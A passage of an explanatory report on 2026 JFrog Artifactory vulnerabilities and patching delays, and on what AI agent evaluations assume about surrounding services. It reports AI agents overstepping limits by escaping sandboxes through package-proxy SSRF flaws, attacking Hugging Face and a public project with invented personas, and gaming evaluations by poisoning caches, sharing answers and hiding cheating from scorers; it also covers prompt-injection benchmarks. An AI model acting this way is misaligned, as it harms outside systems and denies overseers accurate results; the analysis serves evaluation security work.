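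These precautions also slow down research. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models while it introduced them, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Evaluations that need the internet now require separate arrangements to detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. During its review, Anthropic found more configuration errors in its own sandboxes that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems.

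Two other cases that summer also involved internet access without a reported flaw in the sandbox. Meta disclosed in early August that a model under development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, during which the model took unauthorised actions. Neither these cases nor Anthropic's open connection would normally lead to a CVE number for the test environment.

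## The Artifactory disclosures and the race to patch, July to November 2026

JFrog published 19 Artifactory advisories before 2026 and 44 in 2026. All but one of the 44 came out between 27 July and 28 August, after OpenAI's agents had used several previously unknown flaws in the product to leave their sandboxes. Many customers who run Artifactory on their own machines did not keep up with the patches, and by the end of August attackers were breaking into servers through flaws that JFrog had already fixed.

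### What the 44 advisories cover

JFrog published one advisory in January, 13 on 27 July, 25 on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August. The table uses JFrog's severity ratings.

| Type of flaw | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty permission checks | 0 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 18 |
| Login, signature and session errors | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
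| Path traversal | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Exposed secrets or other data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cache poisoning | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Script injection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 17 | 24 | 2 | 44 |

As in earlier years, Artifactory had more flaws because it supports many package formats. JFrog had to make nearly the same fix for .NET, PHP, Puppet and container packages, because a logged-in user could read details of private packages without permission. Five of the six SSRF flaws were each in the code for a different kind of repository.

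JFrog made more than 44 security repairs. *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, its release notes for customers who run their own servers, includes some repairs without CVE numbers. One from 29 June fixed a flaw that let ordinary users download packages they had no right to see. JFrog rated the flaw high severity and urged everyone to upgrade.

### Worse software or a closer search

Most of the 44 flaws were old. JFrog lists releases from 2025 or earlier as affected by 37 of them, though some of its lists may be too broad, since a vendor can write "all versions below this one" without testing each. The other seven affect only branches 7.146 and 7.161, which self-hosting customers first received in April and July 2026. Seven new flaws in about four months is a lot, so new code contributed to the rise, but closer searching for flaws explains most of it.

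More people were certainly looking for flaws. The security company Oligo reported two of the Artifactory flaws on 25 June, according to *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI reported at least one more in July. The surge in Nexus advisories in the same months also suggests that more people were looking.

It is hard to tell how many of the flaws OpenAI found, because JFrog named the finders in most of its older advisories but in none from 2026. In the catalogue record for CVE-2026-42016, a flaw that let an ordinary user gain extra privileges, JFrog (2026) credits Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI. The record for August's critical flaw, *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (JFrog, 2026), lists no finder.

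JFrog reserved CVE-2026-42016 on 23 April, a month before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through Artifactory. So by then, someone at OpenAI had probably found that an ordinary Artifactory account could gain privileges it should not have. OpenAI's research workloads were still sharing one ordinary account in June, when agents became administrators through a different flaw.

### From private report to public notice

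For three of the flaws, the public dates cover every step from report to notice.

OpenAI's agents first used CVE-2026-65616, the administrator flaw, on 26 June. OpenAI found the intrusion on 5 July and told JFrog the next day. JFrog released the fix, version 7.146.27, on 15 July, 9 days after the report, and published the advisory 12 days later, on 27 July. Neither interval includes the 10 days between the first use and the report.

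The 15 July release casts further doubt on JFrog's statement that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" in under two days. No public version with this fix existed when OpenAI rebuilt its server on 6 July, though OpenAI may have received a private one.

The two flaws Oligo reported took longer. JFrog fixed one, a cache-poisoning flaw, in 21 days but announced it 27 days later. It fixed the other in 32 days and announced it the same day.

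The longest delays were between the release of a fix and the advisory. JFrog lists 7.133.11 as the corrected version for CVE-2026-42016, but that version is not among its public releases. The nearest are 7.133.10, from 18 February, and 7.133.12, from 2 March. Customers could install the fix by 2 March at the latest, at least 147 days before the advisory. JFrog may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, or Kortchinsky may have found it in an older version after JFrog had removed it from the newest one.

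| Flaw | Private report | First public fix | Advisory | Fix-to-advisory gap | Added to KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65618, SSRF | Not public | 3 February | 27 July | 174 days | No date found |
| CVE-2026-42016, extra powers for a user | Not public | By 2 March | 27 July | At least 147 days | 11 September |
| CVE-2026-42018, anonymous token | Not public | 28 April on branch 7.146; 12 August on 7.133 | 12 August | 106 days or none | 11 September |
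| CVE-2026-65616, administrator token | 6 July | 15 July | 27 July | 12 days | No date found |
| CVE-2026-69106, cache poisoning | 25 June | 16 July | 12 August | 27 days | No date found |
| CVE-2026-65922, writing to internal data | 25 June | 27 July | 27 July | None | No date found |
| CVE-2026-66384, writing outside a cache folder | Not public | 12 August | 12 August | None | 27 August |
| CVE-2026-82329, login bypass | Not public | 28 August | 28 August | None | 2 September |

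At least nine of the 44 advisories came out between 12 and 174 days after the fix, according to JFrog's version lists and release dates. For the other 35, the first fixed version that JFrog lists came out on the same day as the advisory. The median gap is therefore zero, but several of the long gaps involved important flaws.

The longest gap, 174 days, was for an SSRF flaw, the type of flaw that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet. JFrog fixed this one on 3 February. The release notes list only routine bugs, so a company that kept agents behind Artifactory that spring had no particular reason to install the update.

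JFrog had made late announcements before. Release dates for older versions in its *Artifactory End of Life* show that the company fixed a login bypass in April 2022 but didn't announce it until more than eight months later. However, it announced the cache-poisoning flaw of August 2024 on the day of the fix.

CVE-2026-42018 is a real example of the problem with supporting several branches. Customers on 7.146 got the fix in April, but customers on 7.133 got it 106 days later, on 12 August. In between, anyone who compared the April release with the previous version could have worked out a flaw that customers on 7.133 had no way to patch. Both groups had a fix when the advisory came out.

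JFrog's release notes do not reliably show what customers knew at the time. The April notes now include CVE-2026-69107, which JFrog did not announce until August, so JFrog has probably added CVE numbers to old entries.

### A Friday notice and a Monday break-in

CVE-2026-82329 was the only critical flaw of the year. Anyone who could connect to a server with default settings might gain administrator access without having an account.

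JFrog reserved the CVE number at 14:26 UTC on Friday 28 August and published the record four hours later. It had fixed versions ready for six release branches, and suggested that customers who could not upgrade quickly add a secret key to the server's settings. JFrog has not made public who reported the flaw or when, so the time from report to fix is unknown.

The first known attacks came on 31 August, three days after the notice. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) reported them the next day. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329*, the security company watchTowr had by then seen attackers creating administrator tokens and listing users. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 2 September.

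One of the servers that attackers entered that Monday belonged to OpenInfra Europe, the regional branch of a foundation that supports open-source software for data centres. Zorz (2026), in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised*, reports that OpenInfra Europe discovered the breach only on 15 September, after the server refused access to a legitimate user. OpenInfra Europe took the server offline and told everyone who had downloaded anything from it between 28 August and 15 September to stop using those files.

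OpenInfra Europe would have had to upgrade over the weekend to avoid the break-in. At the end of September, it did not yet know whether the attackers had altered any packages. Its users still had to remove everything they had downloaded over 18 days, because the attackers could have replaced any of the files. An agent that installed one of those files in its sandbox could not easily have noticed a problem.

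### How many servers stayed open

Wiz, which scans companies' cloud systems for weaknesses, measured how many Artifactory servers were still vulnerable in September. Smith (2026), in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*, gives the results:

| Flaw | Time since the advisory | Still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-82329 | Two weeks | 49% |
| CVE-2026-42018 | One month | 62% |
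| CVE-2026-42016 | Six weeks | 59% |

Smith describes the last figure as the share six weeks after the patch, but it was six weeks after JFrog's advisory, and the fix had been available for six months. So more than half of the servers had gone six months without installing any version that contained the fix. Routine updating was much less effective than the table suggests, which fits the evidence from Java projects that most users update only after a warning.

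The figures are also hard to reconcile. On every branch that received both fixes, the fix for CVE-2026-82329 came in a later version than the fix for CVE-2026-42018. If the catalogue record is right that CVE-2026-82329 affected all older versions, every server still open to CVE-2026-42018 was also open to CVE-2026-82329. The share for CVE-2026-82329 should then have been at least as high as the 62% for CVE-2026-42018, but Wiz's figure is 49%.

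Servers running very old versions could explain the difference. JFrog's advisory page lists CVE-2026-82329 as affecting versions starting with 7.111.4, from April 2025, but the JFrog catalogue record includes all earlier versions too. If Wiz followed the advisory page, and at least 13% of the servers it counted ran an older version, both of its figures could be correct. But if the catalogue record is right, those older servers were also vulnerable, and the real share of vulnerable servers was at least 62%. Wiz may instead have counted a different group of servers for each flaw.

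The servers in Wiz's figures were probably mostly in its customers' cloud accounts. Wiz's scanner alerts these customers to weaknesses, so they may patch faster than average. The figures are weak evidence about package proxies in places Wiz doesn't scan, such as a private research network.

The share of servers still unpatched also excludes those that attackers broke into before the upgrade. Smith reports that attackers left backdoors, hostile plugins and web shells (pages that let an attacker send commands to the server). Upgrading Artifactory does not necessarily remove these. On 5 September, JFrog disabled remote plugin installation by default, but plugins already on a server kept working.

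### What the severity scores missed

CVE-2026-66384 let a logged-in user write data outside the folder where Artifactory stores Docker images. JFrog rated its severity medium, and it scored 5.3 out of 10. CISA still added it to the KEV catalog on 27 August, the day before JFrog announced the critical flaw.

The Stack called CVE-2026-66384 critical and wrote that OpenAI's agents had used it to escape their sandbox. That account does not fit JFrog's description of the flaw well, because writing a file in the wrong folder does not by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI's report attributes the escapes to SSRF. The flaw more closely resembles the cache poisoning of 9 July, when agents planted a false test image. CISA listed the flaw a day after OpenAI published its technical report, so the listing may reflect what those agents did rather than a campaign by criminals.

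As with tool servers, CVSS scores can understate the danger here. A flaw scores lower if the attacker needs an account or unusual conditions, but a sandbox often starts with a login to the package proxy, and an agent can easily try thousands of unusual requests.

The scores also treat each flaw separately. CVE-2026-42018 let someone without an account obtain an internal token for the anonymous user, even where the administrator had turned off anonymous access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, scores it 7.5. CVE-2026-42016 scored 8.1 and required an account of some kind. Wiz found attackers combining such flaws to bypass the login and take administrative control, the same result as exploiting the flaw that scored 9.8.

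On the day JFrog announced CVE-2026-42016, CISA assessed that nobody was exploiting it, that attackers could not easily automate an attack, and that an attack would give only partial control. CISA added it and CVE-2026-42018 to the KEV catalog on 11 September, according to the Canadian government's Cyber Centre notice *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

In its notes for the 27 July release, JFrog warned customers that several of the flaws could together allow a critical attack "if Anonymous Access is enabled", and added that this setting is off by default. An administrator who checked the setting and found it off could reasonably have delayed the upgrade. Sixteen days later, JFrog announced that Artifactory could issue an anonymous token even with the setting off.

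Severity scores are an even poorer guide for SSRF flaws. JFrog rated only one of the six high, but an operator that relies on the package proxy to keep agents off the internet should probably treat any SSRF flaw in the proxy as critical.

JFrog's labels do not always match the scores either. It rated one of Oligo's flaws, CVE-2026-65922, as high, while Mascellino gives its score as 5.4, which is in the medium range.

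### JFrog's case for speed

JFrog argues that AI models now find unknown flaws so quickly that the speed of repair has become the most important part of security. It says that leaving a model's discovery unfixed for weeks helps attackers, but that vendors who act at once can use the same models to find and remove flaws before attackers reach them. JFrog also notes that it can protect its cloud customers immediately, while self-hosting customers need more time and coordination to update.

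The 2026 record partly supports this. JFrog released a public fix only nine days after OpenAI's report, and its cloud customers did not have to do anything. But a faster repair would not have helped OpenInfra Europe, whose server was still vulnerable three days after the fix came out. Nor would it have helped the servers in Wiz's count, because all of those flaws already had fixes. By September, the longer delay was usually between the release of a fix and its installation.

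The difference between cloud and self-hosted servers is real, but JFrog sells the cloud service and so has a commercial reason to stress it. Customers who switch to the cloud give up control of the server, as they do with hosted code-execution services.

The long gaps before some notices are harder to reconcile with JFrog's emphasis on speed. Still, no known attack used CVE-2026-42016 before its advisory, and attackers were using it within about six weeks afterwards, so the five-month delay may have protected customers who had not updated.

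Fixing a flaw silently only works while nobody else finds it, though, and OpenAI's agents found several in Artifactory without an advisory to guide them. If other people's agents can do the same, silent fixes will protect fewer of the customers who wait for a warning before updating.

### Why operators still waited

Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted by Smith, thinks companies decide what to patch first based on whether a system faces the internet, and that they should also consider how much other software depends on it. By that measure, a repository manager ranks near the top even if it is behind a firewall.

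The number of releases was another problem. On branch 7.146, JFrog released seven versions between 15 July and 28 August, and each fixed at least one flaw with a CVE number. A company that upgraded on 12 August, after the largest batch of advisories, was out of date within two weeks and exposed to a critical flaw three days after that.

In June, JFrog began releasing new versions of Distribution, a related product that delivers finished software to other sites, as soon as they passed the company's checks. JFrog's *Distribution Release Notes* say that this allows faster patches and that customers can keep updating on their preferred schedule. That is sensible advice for minor updates, but it leaves operators to work out which releases are urgent.

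Many operators also had to move to a newer branch rather than install a small patch. JFrog supports each branch for 18 months, so in August it was still supporting 7.111, 7.117, 7.125 and 7.133 as well as the two newest. Of the 25 flaws it announced on 12 August, 21 affected those older branches but had no listed fix below 7.146, so a fully updated installation on one of them could still have all 21.

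The emergency release of 28 August was similarly limited. Customers on 7.125 could remove the login bypass by installing 7.125.20, but they would still have been vulnerable to CVE-2026-42016. The lowest version JFrog lists as fixing that flaw is 7.133.11.

Moving to a new branch takes work. JFrog changed the default storage software in 7.146 and warned customers who used one kind of encryption not to adopt the new default. Some clusters could not upgrade until an administrator deleted an old block from the configuration. The SSRF fix of 27 July could also make Artifactory reject legitimate addresses for Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, until an administrator approved them. Although attackers needed only a weekend, operators had good reason to test such changes before installing them.

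The newest branch was not clearly the safest choice either. A customer who moved to 7.161 when it came out on 27 July got that day's fixes, but also three flaws that JFrog does not list for 7.146. One of them, which JFrog fixed 16 days later, let a stranger put untrusted packages into the cache.

### The October fixes

On 26 October, JFrog released new versions of 7.146 and 7.161 that fixed "several high severity security issues". It withheld the CVE numbers pending a disclosure review, to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. As of 22 November, its most recent Artifactory advisory was still from August.

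A week after the October release, JFrog released fixes for flaws in other companies' software that Artifactory uses, and this time it gave the CVE numbers straight away.

JFrog has also moved its downloads and detailed release notes behind a customer login. This makes it harder for outsiders to find a flaw by comparing two versions. They can still see when JFrog releases a version, but they often cannot see what it fixed.

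JFrog now warns on its public release page that every version of 7.133 contains flaws that attackers can combine into a critical attack, and advises customers to move to the latest version. It supports the 7.133 branch until July 2027, but the newest 7.133 release on the page dates from 15 September. Customers who stay on that branch cannot tell from the public notes whether they need the October fixes or how to get them.

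## What agent safety evaluations assume about the services around the agent

AI companies and government institutes test agents on the same kinds of sandbox, package proxy and tool server that everyone else uses. A flaw in one of these services can let an agent escape a test, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. It can also make the test result wrong, even if the agent never escapes. The papers that describe these tests cover the agent in much more detail than the services it depends on.

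### Ten evaluations from 2024 to 2026

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, tests whether hostile text can hijack an agent. CAISI, the AI standards centre at the US agency NIST, used it to test agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo simulates all the tools in its four settings, which are an office, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. A simulated tool can pass hostile text to the agent, but there is no real bank or mail server behind it that could have flaws of its own.

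Later benchmarks moved closer to real tools. *MCPTox* (2025) put hidden instructions into the tool descriptions of real MCP servers and tested 20 agents. The attack worked more than 60% of the time on many of them, and 72% of the time on the most vulnerable one. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) extends the attacks to every stage of a tool call. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) has 32 test cases in which the attacker can publish a tool in an MCP registry or break into an open-source repository.

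These benchmarks focus on malicious tools, but most published flaws in tool servers are in servers whose developers meant no harm. An agent that ignored every poisoned tool description would get an excellent score, yet it could still have damaged a user's files through early versions of Anthropic's Git server, which did not restrict its tools to the permitted folders. *When the Manual Lies* also assumes that the attacker has already broken in, so its results don't depend on how well the registry or the repository is protected.

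Capability evaluations instead measure what an agent can do. In *CyberGym* (2025), the agent gets the source code of a program with a known flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. In mid-2025, the best agent solved 22% of the tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes the scoring. An execution server runs each attempt on the flawed program and on the repaired one, and the attempt counts if only the flawed one crashes.

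CyberGym's scoring server runs code and accepts input from agents that are practising attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a CyberGym application, probably a scoring server, that someone had put online without a login. According to OpenAI, the agents took control of the application's container and used it to relay traffic and attack Hugging Face. Modal, the cloud company hosting the application, confirmed that its own isolation had held.

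In March 2026, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers. It is right to test the sandbox itself, but a container is only one part of the boundary. OpenAI's agents got out through the package proxy, which a container test would not have covered.

The table also includes ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running in July, and three sets of tests that Anthropic and AISI ran themselves. In the most recent, AISI simulated software projects to see whether agents would attack a supply chain without permission.

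| Evaluation | Date | Environment | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2024 | Simulated tools | Whether the agent obeys hostile text |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | Real programs | Whether the agent can trigger a known flaw |
| MCPTox | August 2025 | Real MCP servers | Whether the agent obeys poisoned tool descriptions |
| MCP Security Bench | October 2025 | Real tools | Resistance to attacks at each stage of a tool call |
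| SandboxEscapeBench | March 2026 | Containers | Whether the agent can break out |
| ExploitGym | May 2026 | Real programs | Whether the agent can turn a known flaw into an attack |
| *When the Manual Lies* | May 2026 | Standard MCP client | Whether the agent obeys poisoned tools |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Up to July 2026 | Fictional companies; internet open by mistake | Hacking ability |
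| AISI's cyber ranges | July 2026 | Simulated network; internet open on purpose | Hacking ability |
| AISI's supply-chain simulations | September 2026 | Simulated | Unauthorised attacks on suppliers |

### Two ways to get a wrong score

A safety score can be too high because simulated tools have no flaws. Suppose a tester uses a simulated file server to give an agent 1,000 tasks that contain hostile text. The agent obeys the text and does harm in 20 of them, so the tester reports that it is 98% safe.

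Suppose a tester runs an agent on 1,000 tasks with a simulated file server and counts 980 of the runs as safe, a rate of 98%. A company then uses the agent with a real file server that has a path traversal flaw. The agent behaves exactly as before, but in 30 of those 980 tasks it passes on a harmless-looking file name from the text it reads, and the real server overwrites something outside its folder. The tester counted those 30 runs as safe because the simulated server had nothing outside its folder. With the real server, the agent does harm in 50 of the 1,000 tasks, so the true safety rate is 95%.

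A capability score can also be wrong because the agent got some of its answers by exploiting a flaw. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 200 hacking tasks in the intended way and gets 25 more answers by breaking into the server that stores them. Its raw score is 85 out of 200, or 42.5%. Counting the 25 as failures lowers the score to 30%, which may be too low because the agent might have solved some of them properly if it had not found the shortcut. Excluding those 25 tasks gives 60 out of 175, or about 34%. The tester needs to choose between these rules before seeing the results, or the choice may depend on which number looks better.

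A break-in does more damage if agents share a server. An agent that finds the answers can leave them where other agents will read them, so runs that look honest may also be affected. If testers can't tell which agents saw the answers, they have to repeat every run after the break-in. In OpenAI's case, according to Wijk and colleagues, within four hours agents had a method of cheating that worked on any ExploitGym task.

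The cache poisoning of 9 July shows how a flaw in a package proxy can lead to a false evaluation result. OpenAI identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-66384, which JFrog rated medium. The agent planted a false image so that its own target machine would start from it. The agent would then have controlled the target from the beginning and could have completed the task without the skill the test was supposed to measure. Someone reading JFrog's rating would have had little reason to expect that the flaw could affect a measurement of how dangerous a model is.

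Fixing one of these errors doesn't fix the other. A perfectly sealed sandbox would make the capability score reliable, but a safety test with simulated tools would still overstate the agent's safety.

### How ExploitGym works

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser) and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use them to build a working attack on a separate target machine. The target holds a secret string (a flag) that the agent can normally read only by running code with permissions it should not have.

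Capturing the flag isn't enough to count as a success. A second AI agent reads the whole record of the attempt and decides whether the attack used the flaw in the task or some unrelated shortcut. This makes a large difference, as the results from May 2026 show:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
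| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

Counting flags would have raised GPT-5.5's score from 13% to 23%, nearly level with Mythos Preview. In most of the attempts the judge rejected, the agent had found an easier flaw close to the intended one. Wang and colleagues regard this as a sign of ability in its own right, which seems correct, because an agent that finds its own vulnerabilities is at least as worrying as one that exploits those it is given.

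When the researchers checked 58 attempts by hand, one judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. This check tested whether the judges could tell one flaw in the target from another, but it did not cover attacks on the package proxy or the scoring system. A judge should reject such an attack if it appears in the record, but an incomplete record could omit it. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders read.

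ExploitGym sent each agent's traffic through a proxy that allowed access only to Ubuntu's package servers, PyPI and the downloads needed to build V8. The restriction was meant to provide security and to stop agents from searching the web for answers. The paper gives the exact version of each agent program and the number of processors in each machine, but not the name or version of the proxy.

The agents ran in Docker containers, which share the host's kernel. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 22 of the Linux kernel tasks, so the skill being tested could in principle let an agent break out of its container. The paper reports no escape. The host may well have been fully patched, but readers can't check because the paper does not give its kernel version. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over a host through a Linux flaw that was already public.

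OpenAI ran ExploitGym behind its own Artifactory server. Two laboratories can therefore both report ExploitGym scores even though their agents had quite different services around them, so a reader can infer very little about the boundary around an agent from the benchmark's name.

### The tasks that nobody had solved

Wang and colleagues warn that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. They do not have a working solution for every task, because writing one is so difficult.

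OpenAI later reviewed its results and found 198 tasks that no model had ever answered correctly, despite many attempts. These tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised in Artifactory. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that at least one model had solved.

Later models will probably solve some of the 198 never-solved tasks. The experiments in the May paper solved 239 tasks in total and left 659 unsolved, while OpenAI's figure implies that its models had solved 700 by late August. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI made many more attempts, sometimes with far more computing, and may have counted correct answers differently.

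The difficulty of the tasks also may not have directly caused the agents to misbehave. An agent stops when it solves its task, but one that can't solve it keeps working and has more time to explore its environment. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. Evaluators who raise the time or computing limit to measure a model's full ability therefore also give it more opportunity to attack the sandbox.

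ExploitGym gives agents no credit for correctly judging that a flaw cannot be exploited. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made that judgment early and ended the attempt. They may have been right in some cases, but they got the same score as an agent that failed. Giving credit for correct judgments would help, but the tester would first have to know which tasks are impossible.

Evaluators can confirm that a task is possible by keeping a working solution for it, but an agent could steal that solution. Wang and colleagues point out that the lack of complete solutions also makes it harder for models to have learned the answers in training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly to look for solutions that might be stored there. Storing solutions on a machine with no connection to the test would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to write them.

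AISI had a similar experience with a test it did not design to be impossible. In some of its July runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within the permitted scope. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

### What three of the documents disclose

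A reader would need answers to the questions in this table to judge whether a flaw in the agent's surroundings could have affected an evaluation's result. The answers come from the ExploitGym paper, OpenAI's technical report and AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Question | ExploitGym paper, May 2026 | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July 2026 | AISI's cyber ranges, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the agent's tools real? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a simulated network |
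| Does it list the supporting services and their versions? | Services described; no versions | Artifactory and a web cache named; no versions | Not stated |
| Were flaws in those services part of the threat model? | Not stated | Not among the risks listed | Not stated |
| Did anybody test the boundary beforehand? | Not stated | Not stated for these runs | Not stated for these runs |
| Did anybody monitor the services? | Not stated | Yes, with general security tools | General monitoring only |
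| Is there a rule for discarding scores after a breach? | For single attempts that use a shortcut | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI lists three risks that its network controls were meant to address: unauthorised outgoing traffic, forbidden destinations and too little visibility of what models did on the network. The list does not include an attack on the package proxy itself, although the controls depended on that proxy. OpenAI says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

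ExploitGym has the only rule about scores, but it applies to one attempt at a time and would not settle what to do with a whole batch after agents had shared answers. OpenAI doesn't say what it did with the scores from the weeks when agents could reach the internet. This omission is serious because some of those scores may have been used to decide how dangerous a model was.

AISI ran its hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented fake people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through the anonymity network Tor.

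AISI had examined its own infrastructure. Its list of posts includes an April test in which an agent in a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it, and a July exercise that used AI models to search AISI's research platform for wrong settings. In the July incident, no agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to. They did not need to, because AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools.

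Anthropic's arrangement had the same weakness. Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, and without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse. The separation protected Anthropic but not the outside organisations that Claude attacked through the open connection.

Rates from different tests are very hard to compare for this reason. Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found 10 among 122, or about 1 in 12. The roughly two-thousandfold difference does not measure how much better models behave at Anthropic, because the tests differed. Anthropic's total consists of runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and many of these may have offered little reason to use it. AISI gave every agent internet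 access and a difficult task, and counted a wider range of actions.

### OpenAI's test of attacks on infrastructure

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, general instructions it gives research models with the setup from its products, which has longer instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds and a different harness (the program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools).

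In experiments that OpenAI describes as preliminary, the tendency to attack such infrastructure "can drop" to less than 1% of its original level with the production setup. OpenAI attributes this result to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in one part of its report, but elsewhere reports a drop of more than a hundredfold for the ChatGPT harness. The figures are consistent, but it isn't clear whether they describe the same test.

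The result is encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the original rate, the number of runs or the services that the agents could attack. If 20% of agents attacked infrastructure under the research setup, 10,000 runs would contain 2,000 attacks, and a fall to under 1% of that would leave fewer than 20. That would be a great improvement, but even one attack on a shared server might be enough to compromise it. On 19 July, agents used material that earlier agents had left on Artifactory to become its administrators.

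The phrase "can drop" also doesn't specify whether this was the typical result or the best one. The test measures the model's behavior, so it can't show whether the package proxy would withstand an agent that attacked it.

AISI's experience somewhat supports the idea that instructions matter. It had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it was not clear that trained models needed these instructions. But newer models may not behave better. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

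Laboratories have good reason to remove safeguards from capability evaluations, since a test in which safeguards block the model doesn't measure its ability. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's safety filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88% of cases, and it made no progress in the rest. But the filters can be removed without changing the harness. Wang and colleagues got their main results for GPT-5.5 with the ordinary Codex program and only the filters removed. OpenAI could probably do the same, with added instructions to leave the infrastructure alone. It has not said whether that would lower the model's score.

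### Should evaluations leave the infrastructure out?

Many researchers would argue that a benchmark should measure only the agent. Simulated tools stay the same for every model and from year to year, while real services change constantly. Kraishan found that about half of the MCP servers with more than one version had altered their registry details, so a benchmark that used them could give a different result each month for the same model.

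Cost is another good reason not to repeat the benchmark with several package proxies. Each ExploitGym task cost an average of $34.55 with GPT-5.5, so one pass through the benchmark came to about $31,000. Repeating it with three different proxies would triple that, and building and maintaining the proxies would add to the cost.

It also makes sense for security teams to test these services, because they can test a package proxy once for all the evaluations that use it, while a benchmark's author doesn't know what servers each laboratory has. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, evaluators may make better use of their time by working on the models' behaviour.

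These are good reasons not to put a real Artifactory server into every benchmark, but much weaker reasons to report nothing about the server that was used. Listing the proxy's version takes one line, and Wang and colleagues already list versions for the agent programs. Reporting that nobody found a breach, and how they looked for one, would take a few more lines.

Readers need this information to judge whether scores from different laboratories are comparable. If one laboratory's agents could reach the answers through a flaw in a surrounding service and another's could not, their scores are not comparable, even if both used the same carefully standardised tasks.

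A benchmark could also include a faulty service while keeping test conditions controlled. It could give every model the same small imitation package proxy with one known SSRF flaw. The agents would have an ordinary programming task, and the test would record how many exploited the flaw. The proxy would stay the same from month to month, and no real server would be at risk. None of the ten evaluations above does this for a package proxy, though SandboxEscapeBench does something similar with containers.

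In such a test, an agent might recognise that the services are imitations and behave differently. The test would also cover only the flaws its designers had thought of. It could measure whether an agent tends to exploit the services around it, but a security team would still have to test the real services.

The separate security review is the right place for that work, as long as somebody repeats the review when models improve. AISI says that it had once considered open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI had a security team, monitoring tools and outgoing network controls, but it had designed them for a weaker attacker. Before running a capability evaluation, testers should probably estimate whether the new model could break the sandbox. The best evidence is the model's score, which they won't have yet, but they could start with easier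 tasks or a smaller budget and tighten the sandbox if the results are surprisingly good.

### Guidance since July 2026

In August 2025, before the incidents, AISI published a set of sandboxing tools and advised evaluators to use a more secure sandbox for a more capable model or a riskier test. Its main concern at the time was agents that damage infrastructure by accident.

AISI's advice became more specific after its own incident. It recommends three changes for evaluators:

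- Treat internet access as something to justify each time, and limit it in detail where a test needs it.
- Monitor an evaluation while it runs, with a system that can block actions outside its scope.
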